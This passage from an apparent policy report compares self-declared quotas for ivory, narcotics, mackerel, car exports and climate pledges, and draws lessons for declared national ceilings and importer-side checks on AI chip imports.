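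Legal exports then fell from 912 tonnes in 1985 to 805 in 1986, 331 in 1987 and 142 in 1988, according to a Daily Maverick article (2019) by the specialist who gave African governments a method for calculating their quotas. He considered the early results promising. The Ivory Trade Review Group also found a fall, but it pointed out that the 300 tonnes exported in 1987 required killing almost as many elephants as the 900 tonnes exported in 1979. Each elephant was yielding about a third as much ivory, probably because hunters had already killed most of those with large tusks.

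In 1989 CITES members moved all African elephants to Appendix I, which prohibits almost all commercial trade. The United States reported in 2002 that reviewers still disagreed about the ivory export quotas. Some thought the quotas had failed to control the trade, while others credited them with reducing the amount of ivory on the market. The system did not require countries to report and gave them no other incentive to enforce their quotas. A fall in legal exports could also mean that more ivory was being smuggled or that fewer elephants were left.

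The quotas clearly failed to reassure the other members, who replaced them with a ban after four years. It is harder to say whether the quotas would have worked with more time, because exports were falling when the ban came.

### Reviews and suspensions of trade

CITES has no central power to punish a country that exceeds its quota. At most, it can recommend that all members stop trading with the country, either in one species or in every species the convention covers. CITES also has a specific procedure for quotas on some species that have moved from Appendix I to Appendix II. Under this procedure, any member can report that a country isn't respecting its quota. If the Secretariat can't resolve the matter, it informs the Standing Committee, a group of member countries that acts between conferences. The committee may recommend suspending trade after consulting the country.

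Suspensions more often result from the Review of Significant Trade, which looks for Appendix II species at risk from heavy trade. WCMC first selects candidates from the trade records. The Secretariat and consultants then gather information from the countries where the species live, set aside the species that are not at risk, and work out better management for the rest, which may include a quota. A country that ignores the recommendations can face a suspension, so a quota that comes out of this process is not entirely self-declared.

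Brown and Swails report that 31 countries were under recommended trade suspensions in September 2005. The suspensions resulted from the Review of Significant Trade for 25 countries and from inadequate national laws for the other six, three of which had also failed to submit annual reports. By December 2025 the number of countries was about 35, according to the Congressional Research Service. For most of them the recommendation covered only particular species, but for about ten it covered all commercial trade or all trade.

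The threat of suspension often works. When CITES members threatened seven countries with it in the 1990s, five took corrective action immediately and the other two did so within months of losing their trade. Brown and Swails think that damage to a country's reputation usually matters more than the lost income. Fiji's suspension took effect in October 2003 after irregularities in its coral exports. CITES lifted it the following month, when Fiji met the Secretariat's demands on its legislation and coral quotas.

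Other cases take much longer. According to CITES's *Withdrawal of a recommendation to suspend trade* (2026), CITES recommended in February 2024 that its members suspend commercial trade with Oman, and withdrew the recommendation in May 2026, after Oman adopted another law. In the United Arab Emirates, problems remained after 20 years of negotiations. The country left the convention in 1988, rejoined two years later, and stayed even when its trade was suspended in 2001 and 2002, which suggests that it valued membership more than the freedom to ignore the rules.

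The Secretariat can send a mission to a country only with that country's consent, and it has no inspectors for regular checks. Even wealthy importing countries inspect only some of what arrives; the United States inspected about 25% of wildlife shipments in 1994. Brown and Swails describe how a trader could use a permit for 100 parrots to ship 60 legal ones, then add 40 illegal ones when selling the group on to another country. The total would match the permit, so only an official who knew how many parrots had left the first country could detect the fraud.

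## Narcotic drug estimates: import limits that exporters must respect

The drug treaties limit a country's imports, whereas CITES quotas limit its exports. Under the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, each government estimates how much morphine, fentanyl and other controlled drugs it will need in the coming year, and other governments may not let their exporters ship it more than that. Among regimes based on national declarations, this is probably the closest to a declared ceiling on chip imports.

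The preamble to the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1961) calls these drugs "indispensable for the relief of pain and suffering" and addiction a "serious evil". The estimates are meant to allow enough for medicine without leaving a surplus for traffickers.

The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) runs the system. The UN's Economic and Social Council elects its 13 members, who don't represent their governments. By November 2024, 186 countries had joined the treaty in its amended form. The method is older than the treaty. The United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*, a history of the treaty, mentions that an estimates system already existed when the UN took over drug control from the League of Nations under a 1946 protocol.

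### From the estimate to the shipment

Article 19 of the treaty requires each government to estimate, for each drug, how much its patients and researchers will use in the coming year, how much its manufacturers will turn into other products, and how much it wants in stock at the end of the year. If its needs change, it can submit a supplementary estimate and explain why.

Under Article 12, the Board examines these figures and can ask for more information. An estimate becomes the basis for limits on manufacture and imports only after the Board confirms it, according to INCB's *Report of the International Narcotics Control Board for 2024* (2025). The estimates are only partly self-declared, because the Board can publish its own figure if it and a government can't agree, and it sets an estimate for any government that sends nothing.

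The Board publishes the estimates in a yearly volume. For example, INCB's *Narcotic Drugs* (2023) contains the world's estimated requirements for 2024.

Article 21 sets the limit on a country's supply of each drug for the year:

Manufacture + imports ≤ medical and scientific use + use in making other products + exports + additions to stock + special purposes

Special purposes include government emergency reserves. Apart from exports, each item on the right has to stay within the country's estimate.

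Article 31 bars governments from knowingly allowing exports that would take another country above the sum of its total estimate and any amount it intends to re-export. Before each shipment, the importing country's drug authority must issue an import authorisation that names the drug, the quantity, the importer and the exporter. The exporting country's authority must then verify that this document is genuine and issue an export authorisation. A copy of the export authorisation travels with the drugs, and the importing government later returns the authorisation with a note of how much arrived. Both governments therefore have a record of the same shipment from the start, whereas under CITES they may discover a mismatch only when they compare annual reports.

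### Maravia's morphine for one year

Suppose that Maravia, the imaginary country, neither makes nor exports morphine. Its hospitals expect to use 80 kg next year, and the health ministry wants to raise the national stock from 20 kg to 30 kg, so Maravia's estimate is 90 kg. During the year it buys from two countries, A and B.

| Month | Event | Maravia's total estimate | Imports so far | Remaining |
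|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | The year begins | 90 kg | 0 kg | 90 kg |
| March | A ships 50 kg | 90 kg | 50 kg | 40 kg |
| June | B ships 30 kg | 90 kg | 80 kg | 10 kg |
| August | The Board confirms a supplementary estimate of 20 kg for a new cancer ward | 110 kg | 80 kg | 30 kg |
| September | A ships 25 kg | 110 kg | 105 kg | 5 kg |
| October | B ships 15 kg | 110 kg | 120 kg | None; 10 kg over |

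In October exporters could lawfully send only another 5 kg, but Maravia's ministry authorised 15 kg by mistake. Country B could look up Maravia's total of 110 kg, but it may not have noticed the mistake because its own shipments came to only 45 kg and it had no record of what A had sent. CITES importers have the same problem when each sees only the permits for its own shipments. The exporter's check works best against forged authorisations and single orders that are far too large. Only the importing country can keep a full running total as shipments take place.

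The Board can add up the shipments later, because governments send it import and export figures every quarter. Once the figures show that exports to Maravia have exceeded its total estimate, Article 21 allows the Board to notify other governments. They must then stop authorising morphine exports to Maravia for the rest of the year, but all 120 kg may already have arrived by then.

Exports to Maravia can resume if it submits a supplementary estimate that covers both the excess and any further need. If its hospitals need another 8 kg, the supplement has to be 18 kg. An exporting government may also allow a shipment that it considers essential for treating the sick. Maravia has to deduct any excess left at the end of the year from what it can make or import the next year.

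For more serious failures, the Board can also ask a government for an explanation, propose remedies, and bring the matter to the attention of other countries and UN bodies. As a last resort, it can recommend that countries stop importing drugs from the offender, exporting drugs to it, or both.

### Electronic authorisations

Traffickers can forge paper authorisations, and officials take time to check them. The UN drugs office, UNODC, therefore developed an online system, the International Import and Export Authorization System (I2ES), which the Board has administered since 2015. The importing country issues its authorisation in the system, and the exporting country can verify it and reply there.

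Few countries use it regularly. INCB reports that 78 of the more than 200 governments it asks for drug statistics had active accounts by November 2023. In the year to November 2024, only 18 countries uploaded authorisations, with 3,302 for imports and 746 for exports. The gap suggests that many exporters replied outside the system, perhaps because their governments don't use it.

If all countries used I2ES, the Board could in principle keep running totals from the authorisations and warn Country B before its October shipment. Only 18 countries actively use it, so the Board still has to rely largely on later reports.

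### Coverage and diversion

By 1 November 2024, 167 countries and territories had submitted estimates for 2025, or 78% of those the Board had asked. The Board can fill gaps by setting estimates itself, and 33 countries relied on these in 2024. The UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026) attributes the system's success to its coverage of all countries, including those that have not joined the treaties.

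The Board found few possible breaches in the narcotics trade of 2023. It contacted 18 countries about possible excess imports or exports, and six had replied by November 2024. It also asked 32 countries about differences between their trade figures and those of their partners. The 21 that replied mostly blamed reporting mistakes, such as clerical errors or naming a transit country as the buyer or seller. Some countries confirmed their figures, and the Board then questioned their trading partners. The Board makes few of these checks in person, and the UN's shortage of cash prevented it from visiting any countries in 2024.

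The UN Information Service describes diversion from legal supplies as "very low". This is INCB's assessment of its own system, but the history of psychotropic substances, such as sedatives and stimulants, gives some independent reason to believe it. A 1971 treaty required import and export authorisations for only some of these drugs. Traffickers diverted large amounts of the others from legal trade in the 1970s and 1980s, so the UN asked governments to require authorisations for them too. All major trading countries now do, and INCB knows of only one diversion of psychotropic substances from international trade in recent years. Authorisations may not be the only reason, since traffickers can now make potent synthetic drugs themselves and may have less need to divert medicines.

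Countries often import more of a psychotropic substance than the yearly need they voluntarily declare. In 2023, INCB counted 310 cases of this in 101 countries and territories. Many of the declared figures may have been out of date, because 64 governments had not fully revised theirs for at least three years. Diversion still remained rare, which suggests that authorising each shipment does more to prevent it than the yearly total does. A chip-exporting country that mainly wants to stop smuggling could therefore benefit from authorising shipments even without a ceiling. But authorisations alone would not limit how much computing power a country acquires.

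The estimates also don't prevent harm from drugs that a country imports or makes within its limits. Global manufacture of the painkiller oxycodone rose to a record 138 tonnes in 2013, and people misusing prescription oxycodone have died of overdoses, especially in North America. The system can keep legal supply close to a country's declared need but can't ensure doctors prescribe the drugs wisely.

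### Patients without pain relief

The main objection to the system is that it can keep medicine from patients. If a government estimates that it needs 5 kg of morphine when its patients need 50 kg, exporters have to stop at 5 kg even if they have more to sell.

Many countries use very few opioid painkillers. INCB measures consumption in standard daily doses per million people per day. It considers 100 to 200 doses inadequate and anything lower very inadequate. In 2023 the average was 42 in Africa, 43 in South Asia, and 130 in Central America and the Caribbean. UNODC told a UN meeting in March 2026 that 7% of people consume 90% of the world's opioid painkillers, measured as morphine, according to the unofficial notes in CND Blog's *Plenary* (2026).

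The INCB replies that the world has enough raw material and that governments' estimates are part of the problem. Manufacturers made 178.8 tonnes of morphine in 2023, of which only about 32.5 tonnes went directly to medical use. The INCB's report for 2023 attributed the unequal supply to countries that did not estimate their needs accurately. Its report for 2024 added economic interests, poor training and national regulations as causes. INCB (2026) says only that low estimates "may" be a cause and also points to humanitarian emergencies. The INCB trains officials to make better estimates and has written a guide with the World Health Organization. In an emergency, exporters can ship without an import authorisation or an estimate, and the importing country doesn't have to include urgent deliveries in its estimates.

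This answers the claim that the treaty requires scarcity, but the system can still contribute to shortages, because the treaty binds exporters to a government's estimate even when it is mistaken. A government that calculates next year's need from last year's use may also repeat the mistake, since patients who never received morphine don't appear in its figures. However, a government that recognises a shortage can file a supplementary estimate at any time.

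Comparing each country's use with its estimate would help show how much the estimates keep patients from getting these drugs. If hospitals use far less than the estimate allows, the obstacle is more likely to be price or a lack of trained doctors. The estimate is part of the problem if imports keep reaching the limit while patients go without.

The Board now pays more attention to access. *INCB recommends increased morphine production for palliative care* (2025), from IDPC, a network of drug policy organisations, describes this as a notable shift over the past decade.

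### What could work for AI chips

The exporter's duty is the most useful feature to copy. If Maravia declared a ceiling of 25,000 H100-equivalents and its suppliers agreed not to exceed it, Maravia's ministry could no longer break the limit just by issuing too many import licences. Because few companies make advanced chips, the governments of those companies could also share a running total of shipments more easily than the world's drug exporters can, and so avoid the mistake that let 120 kg of morphine into Maravia. Governments could also authorise chip shipments individually, since they already use import certificates for other strategic goods.

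A yearly import limit suits morphine better than chips because patients use up the morphine, while a country's stock of chips can keep growing even if the limit stays fixed.

Supplementary estimates would be harder to copy. The Board can compare a request for 20 kg of morphine with the number of patients in a new cancer ward. There is no similar test of how many chips a country needs, because a developer can nearly always find a use for more. An independent board would have little basis for refusing an increase or setting a limit for a country that declared none. A fixed waiting period, like the one in Maravia's chip declaration, would not require anyone to judge the country's needs.

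The drug system also depends on broad agreement about its purpose. Most governments want patients to have painkillers and don't want legal supplies to reach traffickers, and they gain little from importing more morphine than their hospitals can use. Extra AI chips, by contrast, could give a country economic and military advantages, so both the importer and a friendly supplier would have reasons to exceed the limit. A rival supplier might use a low limit as an excuse to withhold chips.

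The trade controls can work without agreement on all drug policy. INCB (2026) reports growing disputes in the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs over non-medical cannabis and over how to reduce the harm from drug use. In 2024 the commission adopted resolutions by vote for the first time, and in 2025 its members requested votes on every draft. The trade controls still worked without major problems in 2024, probably because these disputes were not about whether hospitals should have morphine. Governments that wanted to copy the system for chips would need a similarly narrow shared goal. Preventing diversion to criminals might qualify, but limiting the computing power of the leading countries does not yet have that kind of support.

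## Whether limits that countries set for themselves restrain them

A country that sets its own limit can set it too high to restrain anything. Maravia, the imaginary country, set an import ceiling of 25,000 H100-equivalents when its operators planned to buy only 20,000. Most of the governments' reptile quotas that Morton and colleagues could test were also higher than earlier trade. Other self-set limits have been more restrictive. The mackerel quotas of the North-East Atlantic, Japan's limit on car exports in the 1980s and the climate pledges under the Paris Agreement help to explain when a self-set limit restrains a country.

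### Compliance and restraint

Restraint is the difference between what a country would have done without its limit and what it did:

Restraint = quantity without the limit − actual quantity

Suppose that three countries would each import 20,000 H100-equivalents next year if they had no ceiling.

| Country (invented) | Declared ceiling | Actual imports | Within the ceiling? | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
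| A | 25,000 | 20,000 | Yes | 0 |
| B | 12,000 | 12,000 | Yes | 8,000 |
| C | 10,000 | 13,000 | No | 7,000 |

The compliance rate is two in three. Country A complied, but its limit did not reduce its imports. Country C exceeded its limit but still imported 7,000 fewer chips than it would have without one. If C had copied A's ceiling and imported 20,000 chips, compliance would have risen to 100%, but the total reduction in imports would have fallen from 15,000 chips to 8,000.

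Nobody can observe what a country would have done without its limit. Analysts can compare its imports with last year's, but demand for AI chips grows so fast that this hides real restraint. For example, if Maravia would have bought 20,000 chips this year but a ceiling held it to 15,000, the ceiling kept out 5,000. If it imported 12,000 last year, though, its imports still rose by 3,000. Analysts can also use companies' plans, which are more current, but companies can easily inflate them.

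Permit prices can help show whether a limit restrains anyone. The European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, caps emissions and lets companies trade permits. Christoph recalls in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that regulators at first handed out too many permits and the price crashed. A price near zero is a good sign that companies can meet the cap at almost no cost. Regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47%, though cleaner technology would have produced some of that fall anyway. If Maravia auctioned its chip import licences, the price would give other governments a rough idea of how tight its ceiling was.

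A country's limit can also reduce computing power at home by more than it does worldwide. The manufacturer may sell the chips that Maravia doesn't buy to a customer abroad, and Maravia's developers may rent them from that customer.

### Mackerel quotas in the North-East Atlantic

North-East Atlantic mackerel swim through the waters of the EU, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland, and Russian boats catch them mostly in international waters. Each autumn the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific organisation, advises how much these fleets should catch in total. The governments have never all agreed for long on how to divide that total, so each declares a quota for its own boats. The table uses figures from ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025), in thousands of tonnes.

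| Year | Advised catch | Sum of declared quotas | Actual catch | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 774 | 1,057 | 1,100 | 42% |
| 2017 | 857 | 1,173 | 1,161 | 35% |
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 1,024 | 86% |
| 2019 | 770 | 864 | 838 | 9% |
| 2020 | 922 | 1,091 | 1,032 | 12% |
| 2021 | 852 | 1,199 | 1,083 | 27% |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 1,047 | 32% |
| 2023 | 782 | 1,188 | 1,057 | 35% |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 898 | 21% |
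| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 (forecast) | 31% |

Every year from 2019 to 2024, the combined catch was below the combined quotas but above the scientific advice. Over those six years the fleets used 91% of their quotas and caught about 1.1 million tonnes more than ICES advised, an excess that checking compliance alone would not have revealed.

According to the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks*, the six coastal parties agreed in October 2024 on a total of 576,958 tonnes for 2025, exactly what ICES advised. But they had not agreed how to divide it, and the quotas that governments then declared came to 760,714 tonnes, 32% more. A government that cuts its quota alone bears the whole loss, and foreign boats may catch the fish that its own boats leave behind.

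By 2025 the spawning stock, the total weight of fish old enough to breed, was down to 2.74 million tonnes. ICES considers a stock below 3.07 million tonnes at risk of producing too few young fish. It advised cutting the catch by 70% for 2026, to 174,357 tonnes. The UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands chose 299,010 tonnes instead, according to the UK Government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025).

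The higher figure also came from ICES, whose advice lists it as an alternative based on a different rule. ICES estimated that the stock would have a 50% chance of still being below the danger level in 2027 with a catch of 174,357 tonnes, and a 57% chance with a catch of 299,010 tonnes. The Pelagic Advisory Council, which advises the EU on these fisheries, complained that two ICES groups had made conflicting recommendations after ICES changed its guidelines for badly depleted stocks (PelAC 2026). When scientists disagree about the safe total, it is easier for governments to pick the larger one.

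The four governments gave themselves 79.45% of their total, which left about a fifth for the EU, Greenland and Russia. Each could also exceed its quota by up to 10%, provided it deducted the excess from the next year's quota.

EU members had already adopted the full 70% cut. Talks on sharing the catch ended without agreement in early March 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *North Atlantic mackerel talks stall as overfishing fears clash with diplomacy*. On 30 March the EU relaxed its cut to 48%, as Agence Europe's *EU limits reduction in mackerel fishing quotas in 2026 in North-East Atlantic* (2026) reports. The European Commission (2026) explained in a letter to the Pelagic Advisory Council that it wanted a level playing field for EU fishers. The coastal states' quotas then came to about 108% of the 299,010 tonnes, and Russia set itself another 67,548 tonnes. The total of roughly 390,000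 tonnes is more than twice what ICES advised and close to the 2026 catch of about 400,000 tonnes forecast in NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026).

The catch still fell by almost half from 2025, so the quotas probably restrained the fleets, though scarcer fish may explain part of the fall. The restraint came only after the stock was below the danger level.

ICES has since doubled the catch it advises, to 352,938 tonnes for 2027, and now estimates the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes. Most of the improvement must come from revised estimates or from more young fish than expected, because a year earlier ICES had forecast only 2.78 million tonnes for 2026 even if nobody fished at all. It is therefore doubtful that the improvement vindicates the total catch that governments set for 2026, as the chair of a Scottish industry group thinks it does (Strong, 2026, *Industry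 welcomes mackerel stock increase*). The Blue Marine Foundation, a conservation group, says the stock has fallen 72% since 2016.

In October 2026, all six coastal parties accepted ICES's total catch for 2027 but again failed to agree on how to share it, according to the Russian trade news site Fishnews. After the same kind of agreement in 2024, quotas were a third too high.

### Japan's limit on car exports

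Japan limited its car exports to the United States under threat of an American quota, though the limit is often called voluntary. Japanese companies shipped about 1.82 million cars to the United States in 1980, while American carmakers were losing money and laying off workers. Senators John Danforth and Lloyd Bentsen introduced a bill to cap Japanese imports at 1.6 million a year. On 1 May 1981, before Congress could pass it, Japan announced that it would export no more than 1.68 million cars in the year starting that April, about 8% fewer than in 1980. By setting the limit itself, Japan got a slightly higher number than the bill proposed and kept control of how to apply it.

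Japan's trade ministry divided the ceiling among the carmakers, largely according to their past exports, and monitored their shipments. It could have required export licences if a company ignored its allocation. The ceiling stayed at 1.68 million for three years, rose to 1.85 million in 1984 and reached 2.3 million in 1985, after the Reagan administration stopped asking for a limit. Japan kept some form of ceiling until 1994. (Trade rules in force since 1995 prohibit such arrangements.)

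A limit on the number of cars gave companies a reason to sell more expensive ones. Robert Feenstra's *Voluntary Export Restraint in U.S. Autos, 1980–81* (1984) attributed about two-thirds of the first year's rise in import prices to cars being larger, more powerful or better equipped. Honda launched its luxury brand Acura in the United States in 1986, and Toyota and Nissan followed with Lexus and Infiniti in 1989. A country with a ceiling on the number of AI chips would have the same incentive to import the most powerful ones, so a ceiling on total computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, is safer.

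The limit raised car prices for American buyers. Robert Crandall of the Brookings Institution estimated in *Import Quotas and the Automobile Industry* (1984) that by 1983 it had added roughly $1,000 to the price of a Japanese car and $400 to the price of an American one. American carmakers gained because their Japanese competitors could not sell more cars. The Japanese companies could also earn more on each car, whereas under a tariff the US government would have collected part of the higher price.

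Economists disagree about when the ceiling restrained exports. *Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles* (Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes, 1999) found little clear effect on prices in the first years, when a recession had reduced demand for cars, but a strong effect in the later 1980s. It also found no clear gain in Japanese companies' profits. So it is hard to say how much a limit restrained exports, even with a published ceiling, good sales records and years of price data.

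Japanese companies also built factories in the United States. Honda began making cars in Ohio in 1982, and Nissan began making trucks in Tennessee in 1983. Vehicles from these factories didn't count toward the export ceiling, much as computing power that a developer rents abroad doesn't count toward its country's chip imports. In the last years of the ceiling, Japan exported fewer cars than the limit allowed.

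### Climate pledges under the Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement, countries choose their own climate targets, called nationally determined contributions. Each target should reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", but no country has to reach its target. Countries are normally due to report their progress every two years, and experts review the reports. All the parties also assess their collective progress every five years. A committee can follow up when a country submits no target, but it can't punish anyone.

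The targets for 2035 were due on 10 February 2025, and only about a dozen of the 195 parties met the deadline. The UN's climate secretariat hoped to receive the rest by September. By the end of that month, 64 parties with about 30% of the world's emissions had submitted new targets. Roughly 120 had done so by the end of the November climate conference.

The UN Environment Programme measures what the pledges add up to. Its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects the following warming this century.

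| Scenario | Warming above pre-industrial levels |
|---|---|
| Governments continue their current policies | 2.8 °C |
| Governments fully carry out their pledges | 2.3–2.5 °C |
| Goal of the Paris Agreement | Well below 2 °C, with efforts to stay at 1.5 °C |

Governments' policies therefore fall short of their pledges, which in turn fall short of the goal they agreed on. The programme estimates that fully meeting the pledges would cut emissions in 2035 by about 15% from their 2019 level. Limiting warming to 2 °C would require a cut of 35%, and limiting it to 1.5 °C would require 55%.

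Projected warming has fallen since countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, when the world was heading for 3 to 3.5 °C under existing policies. It is unclear how much the pledges contributed, because solar panels and batteries have become far cheaper since then, and countries would have bought many of them without a treaty. The 2025 projections were lower than those of the year before, but the UN Environment Programme attributed 0.1 °C of the change to new methods and expected the American withdrawal from the agreement to cancel another 0.1 °C.

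Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, considers the Paris Agreement a failure and notes that a recent twelve-month period was more than 1.5 °C warmer than pre-industrial times. The agreement's goal refers to a long-term average, so one hot year doesn't breach it, but it shows how little room is left.

### What made some limits bind

Outside pressure seems to have mattered most. Japan acted because the US Congress was ready to act if it didn't. The other members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC) eventually lost patience with Russia's mackerel quota. They limited Russian catches in international waters to 1,495 tonnes from August 2026 and agreed not to refuel Russian vessels that exceed the limit, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian overfishing triggers sweeping bans on mackerel vessels in EU, UK waters*. The EU, the UK and Iceland also decided to close their ports to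 such vessels. Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год* reports that a majority of NEAFC members gave Russia 1,765 tonnes for 2027 over its objection, which means Russia's limit is no longer self-declared.

Pressure from customers did much less to restrain catches. The mackerel fishery lost its Marine Stewardship Council sustainability label in 2019, which World Fishing links to continued overfishing, yet the fleets caught more than a million tonnes in each of the next four years.

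This suggests that countries that sell AI chips could probably get a mid-sized importer to set itself a tight limit by threatening to impose a tighter one. Nobody has comparable power over the United States, and American pressure on China has so far encouraged it to make its own chips.

A shared estimate of the safe total helps because it shows when national limits add up to more than that total. Anyone can compare the mackerel quotas with ICES's advice, or the climate pledges with a temperature goal. AI has no such figure, and the published proposals for a maximum training run differ by a factor of a thousand. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* reports that most experts who compare climate and AI regulation want an expert body for AI like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. Such a body could narrow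 the range of proposals, but it would not settle how to divide the total among countries, which is the issue on which the mackerel talks keep failing.

Review can show that a limit is weak, but it doesn't tighten the limit. ICES has published the excess in mackerel quotas year after year but can't change the quotas, and reviewers under the Paris Agreement can't change a country's target. Governments may also be reluctant to criticise each other's missed targets because doing so draws attention to their own. For AI, a useful review would have to examine the declared baseline as well as the limit.

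Companies can come to support a limit if they profit from the scarcity it creates. A Japanese carmaker with a guaranteed share of a smaller and more profitable market had less reason to fight the ceiling. A tight ceiling on chip imports could please data-centre operators that already own many chips, because they could charge more for computing power. They would also have a reason to keep out new competitors and to oppose raising the ceiling later, even when raising it would be sensible. Christoph proposes auctioning permits for the largest training runs, which would give more of this gain to the public. Fishing companies also earn more per tonne when fish are scarce, but all the fleets benefit from the higher price, while only the fleet that cut its quota catches less.

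### Whether voluntary pledges lead to firmer limits or replace them

The best argument for self-declared limits is that countries will agree to them. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding, jointly negotiated emissions targets for industrialised countries, and the United States never ratified it. More than 190 parties joined the Paris Agreement, which lets them choose their own targets. The same argument is attractive for AI because the United States opposes global governance of the technology, and a pledge may be all it would consider.

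However, broad participation matters less for AI than for the climate. Perlo notes that a few countries, mainly the United States and China, control the most advanced computing power. A hundred declarations from countries with few chips would cover a small part of the world's capacity.

Supporters also expect pledges to build trust. A country that reports honestly for several years under a loose limit gives others some evidence that its figures are reliable, which would help if it later declared a tight one. But decades of declared quotas and shared data have not produced trust over mackerel. The European Commission complained in its letter that Norway and the UK had claimed much higher shares than in 2020 and now seemed to expect the EU to accept less than its historical share. Once governments expect a negotiated cap, they can use a high number as a bargaining position. A country that thinks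 a future AI treaty will divide computing power according to current levels has a reason to declare a high limit and build up to it.

Perlo draws the opposite lesson from the climate talks. The talks took 21 years to produce an agreement whose main targets don't bind anyone. He thinks AI is moving too fast for governments to repeat this, so he wants them to start work on binding agreements immediately. People who hold this view worry that a weak pledge relieves the pressure for a real limit, because a government can answer critics by pointing to the number it has already declared.

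There is little evidence that self-declared limits replace stronger agreements. The Kyoto Protocol was binding and also failed, so it is far from clear that the Paris pledges displaced a stronger treaty that countries would have kept. The mackerel dispute is stronger evidence. Each government can declare its own quota and keep fishing when talks fail, so none of them has to compromise. If boats had to stay in port until everyone agreed on shares, the governments would probably have reached a deal years ago. Self-declared AI limits could make it just as easy for governments to go without a deal, although there are currently no serious negotiations on a joint cap for them to disrupt.

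A government could reduce this risk by declaring two limits, one that applies now and a lower one that takes effect if a named rival declares a matching limit. Maravia might declare 25,000 H100-equivalents and offer to go down to 15,000 if its rival did too. Governments do respond to each other's limits, as the EU did when it relaxed its mackerel cut after its neighbours chose a higher total. A conditional offer would give them a reason to lower their limits, provided each could check what the other imported.

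## Checks by the importing country on chips and models

A country that offers to lower its ceiling if a rival does the same needs to know what the rival imports. The rival's own customs officers and regulators see the goods arrive, so they can find out more than any outsider. Through importer-side checks, they could confirm that a shipment or service is authorised and within the declared limit.

### One shipment of servers

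Suppose a data-centre operator in the imaginary country of Maravia orders 100 servers with eight H100s each. This would use 800 of the 25,000 H100-equivalents allowed under Maravia's import ceiling. The government could check the order at seven points.

| Step | What Maravia does | What this can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import licence | Checks the buyer and deducts 800 from the year's allowance | Orders above the ceiling, buyers with no data centre | A buyer that lies about who will use the servers |
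| Match with the exporter's authorisation | Asks the exporting government to confirm the parties, chip model and quantity | Forged papers, altered quantities | A false story that the buyer told both governments |
| Customs classification | Compares the declared goods with their code, weight and price | Servers declared as cheaper equipment | AI servers declared as ordinary servers at a believable price |
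| Serial numbers | Records the number of every server and chip | Substituted machines | Machines with false labels |
| Confirmation of delivery | Confirms that 100 servers reached the data centre | Losses and diversion on the way | Anything that happens afterwards |
| Inspection of the data centre | Finds the servers and checks that they are running | Servers still in boxes, empty racks | Who uses the chips from abroad |
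| Later check | Repeats the inspection or asks the chips for their location | Servers that have left since the first visit | Servers that leave after the last visit |

A shipment to Shanghai in May 2025 shows what customs officers could notice. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that a Chinese company received goods worth $11 million by air from Malaysia. The customs document described them as "storage chassis", the housings of data-storage equipment, but listed them under the code for computing servers. Each unit cost $264,108, which implies about 42 units. That price is far too high for a chassis but about right for a server with chips of the H100's generation. An officer who compared the description, code and price would have had good reason to open a unit.

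Serial numbers help trace a chip's buyer only if someone with the sales records is willing to look them up. In a Shanghai loan document, Bloomberg's reporters found the serial number of a rack that holds 72 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which have never been legal to ship to China without an American licence. They used a public warranty database to identify the manufacturer, Gigabyte, but Gigabyte would not tell them who bought the rack. An importing government could avoid this problem by recording serial numbers at the border and giving the list to the exporting government. If one of Maravia's servers then turned up in another country, both governments would know which operator last had it.

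An inspection can raise suspicions without settling them. In September 2024, an American export-control official visited a Malaysian data centre used by Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Some of the Nvidia equipment there was still in its original boxes, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of New York Times reporting. American officials worried that the equipment would be moved elsewhere after the visit, but had no proof.

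Inspectors who return later don't have to find every server. If ten of Maravia's 100 servers have disappeared and the inspectors pick 20 serial numbers at random, they have about a 90% chance of picking at least one missing server. If only two have disappeared, the chance falls to 36%. The inspectors should pick the numbers on the day of the visit, because an operator who knew them in advance could put false labels on other machines.

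### Import certificates in the Cold War

Western governments set up a similar procedure in the early 1950s for goods that could help the Soviet military. They coordinated their export controls through CoCom, an informal committee in Paris that operated until 1994. Before a sale, the importer obtained an import certificate from its own government and promised to bring the goods into the country and not to send them elsewhere without permission. The exporter attached the certificate to its application for an export licence. After the goods arrived, the importing country's customs service could issue a delivery verification certificate, which went back to the exporting government.

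The procedure's main strength was that an importer who broke its promise also broke its own country's law. That country's police could search the importer's premises and question its staff, which the exporting government had no power to do there.

But a delivery certificate confirmed that the goods had arrived, not that they stayed, and exporting governments did not ask for one with every sale. Smugglers could also buy through countries outside the arrangement. In 1983 Swedish and West German customs officers seized parts of an American VAX computer system on its way to the Soviet Union. A West German dealer had ordered it through a company in South Africa, the destination on the American export licence.

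Certificates also could not help when the exporter lied. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, after telling the Japanese government they were a simpler model. The importing government was the buyer, so it had no reason to report the sale.

The number of diversions the certificates prevented is hard to estimate, because smugglers who gave up left no record. The United States ended its general requirement for them in 2015, though some other countries still issue them. The procedure probably worked best when both governments wanted to keep the goods from the same buyer. The United States and Malaysia could use it for AI chips if Malaysia shared the American aim, but it would be of little use for sales to a country whose government wants the chips.

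### Malaysia's export permits and disclosure plan

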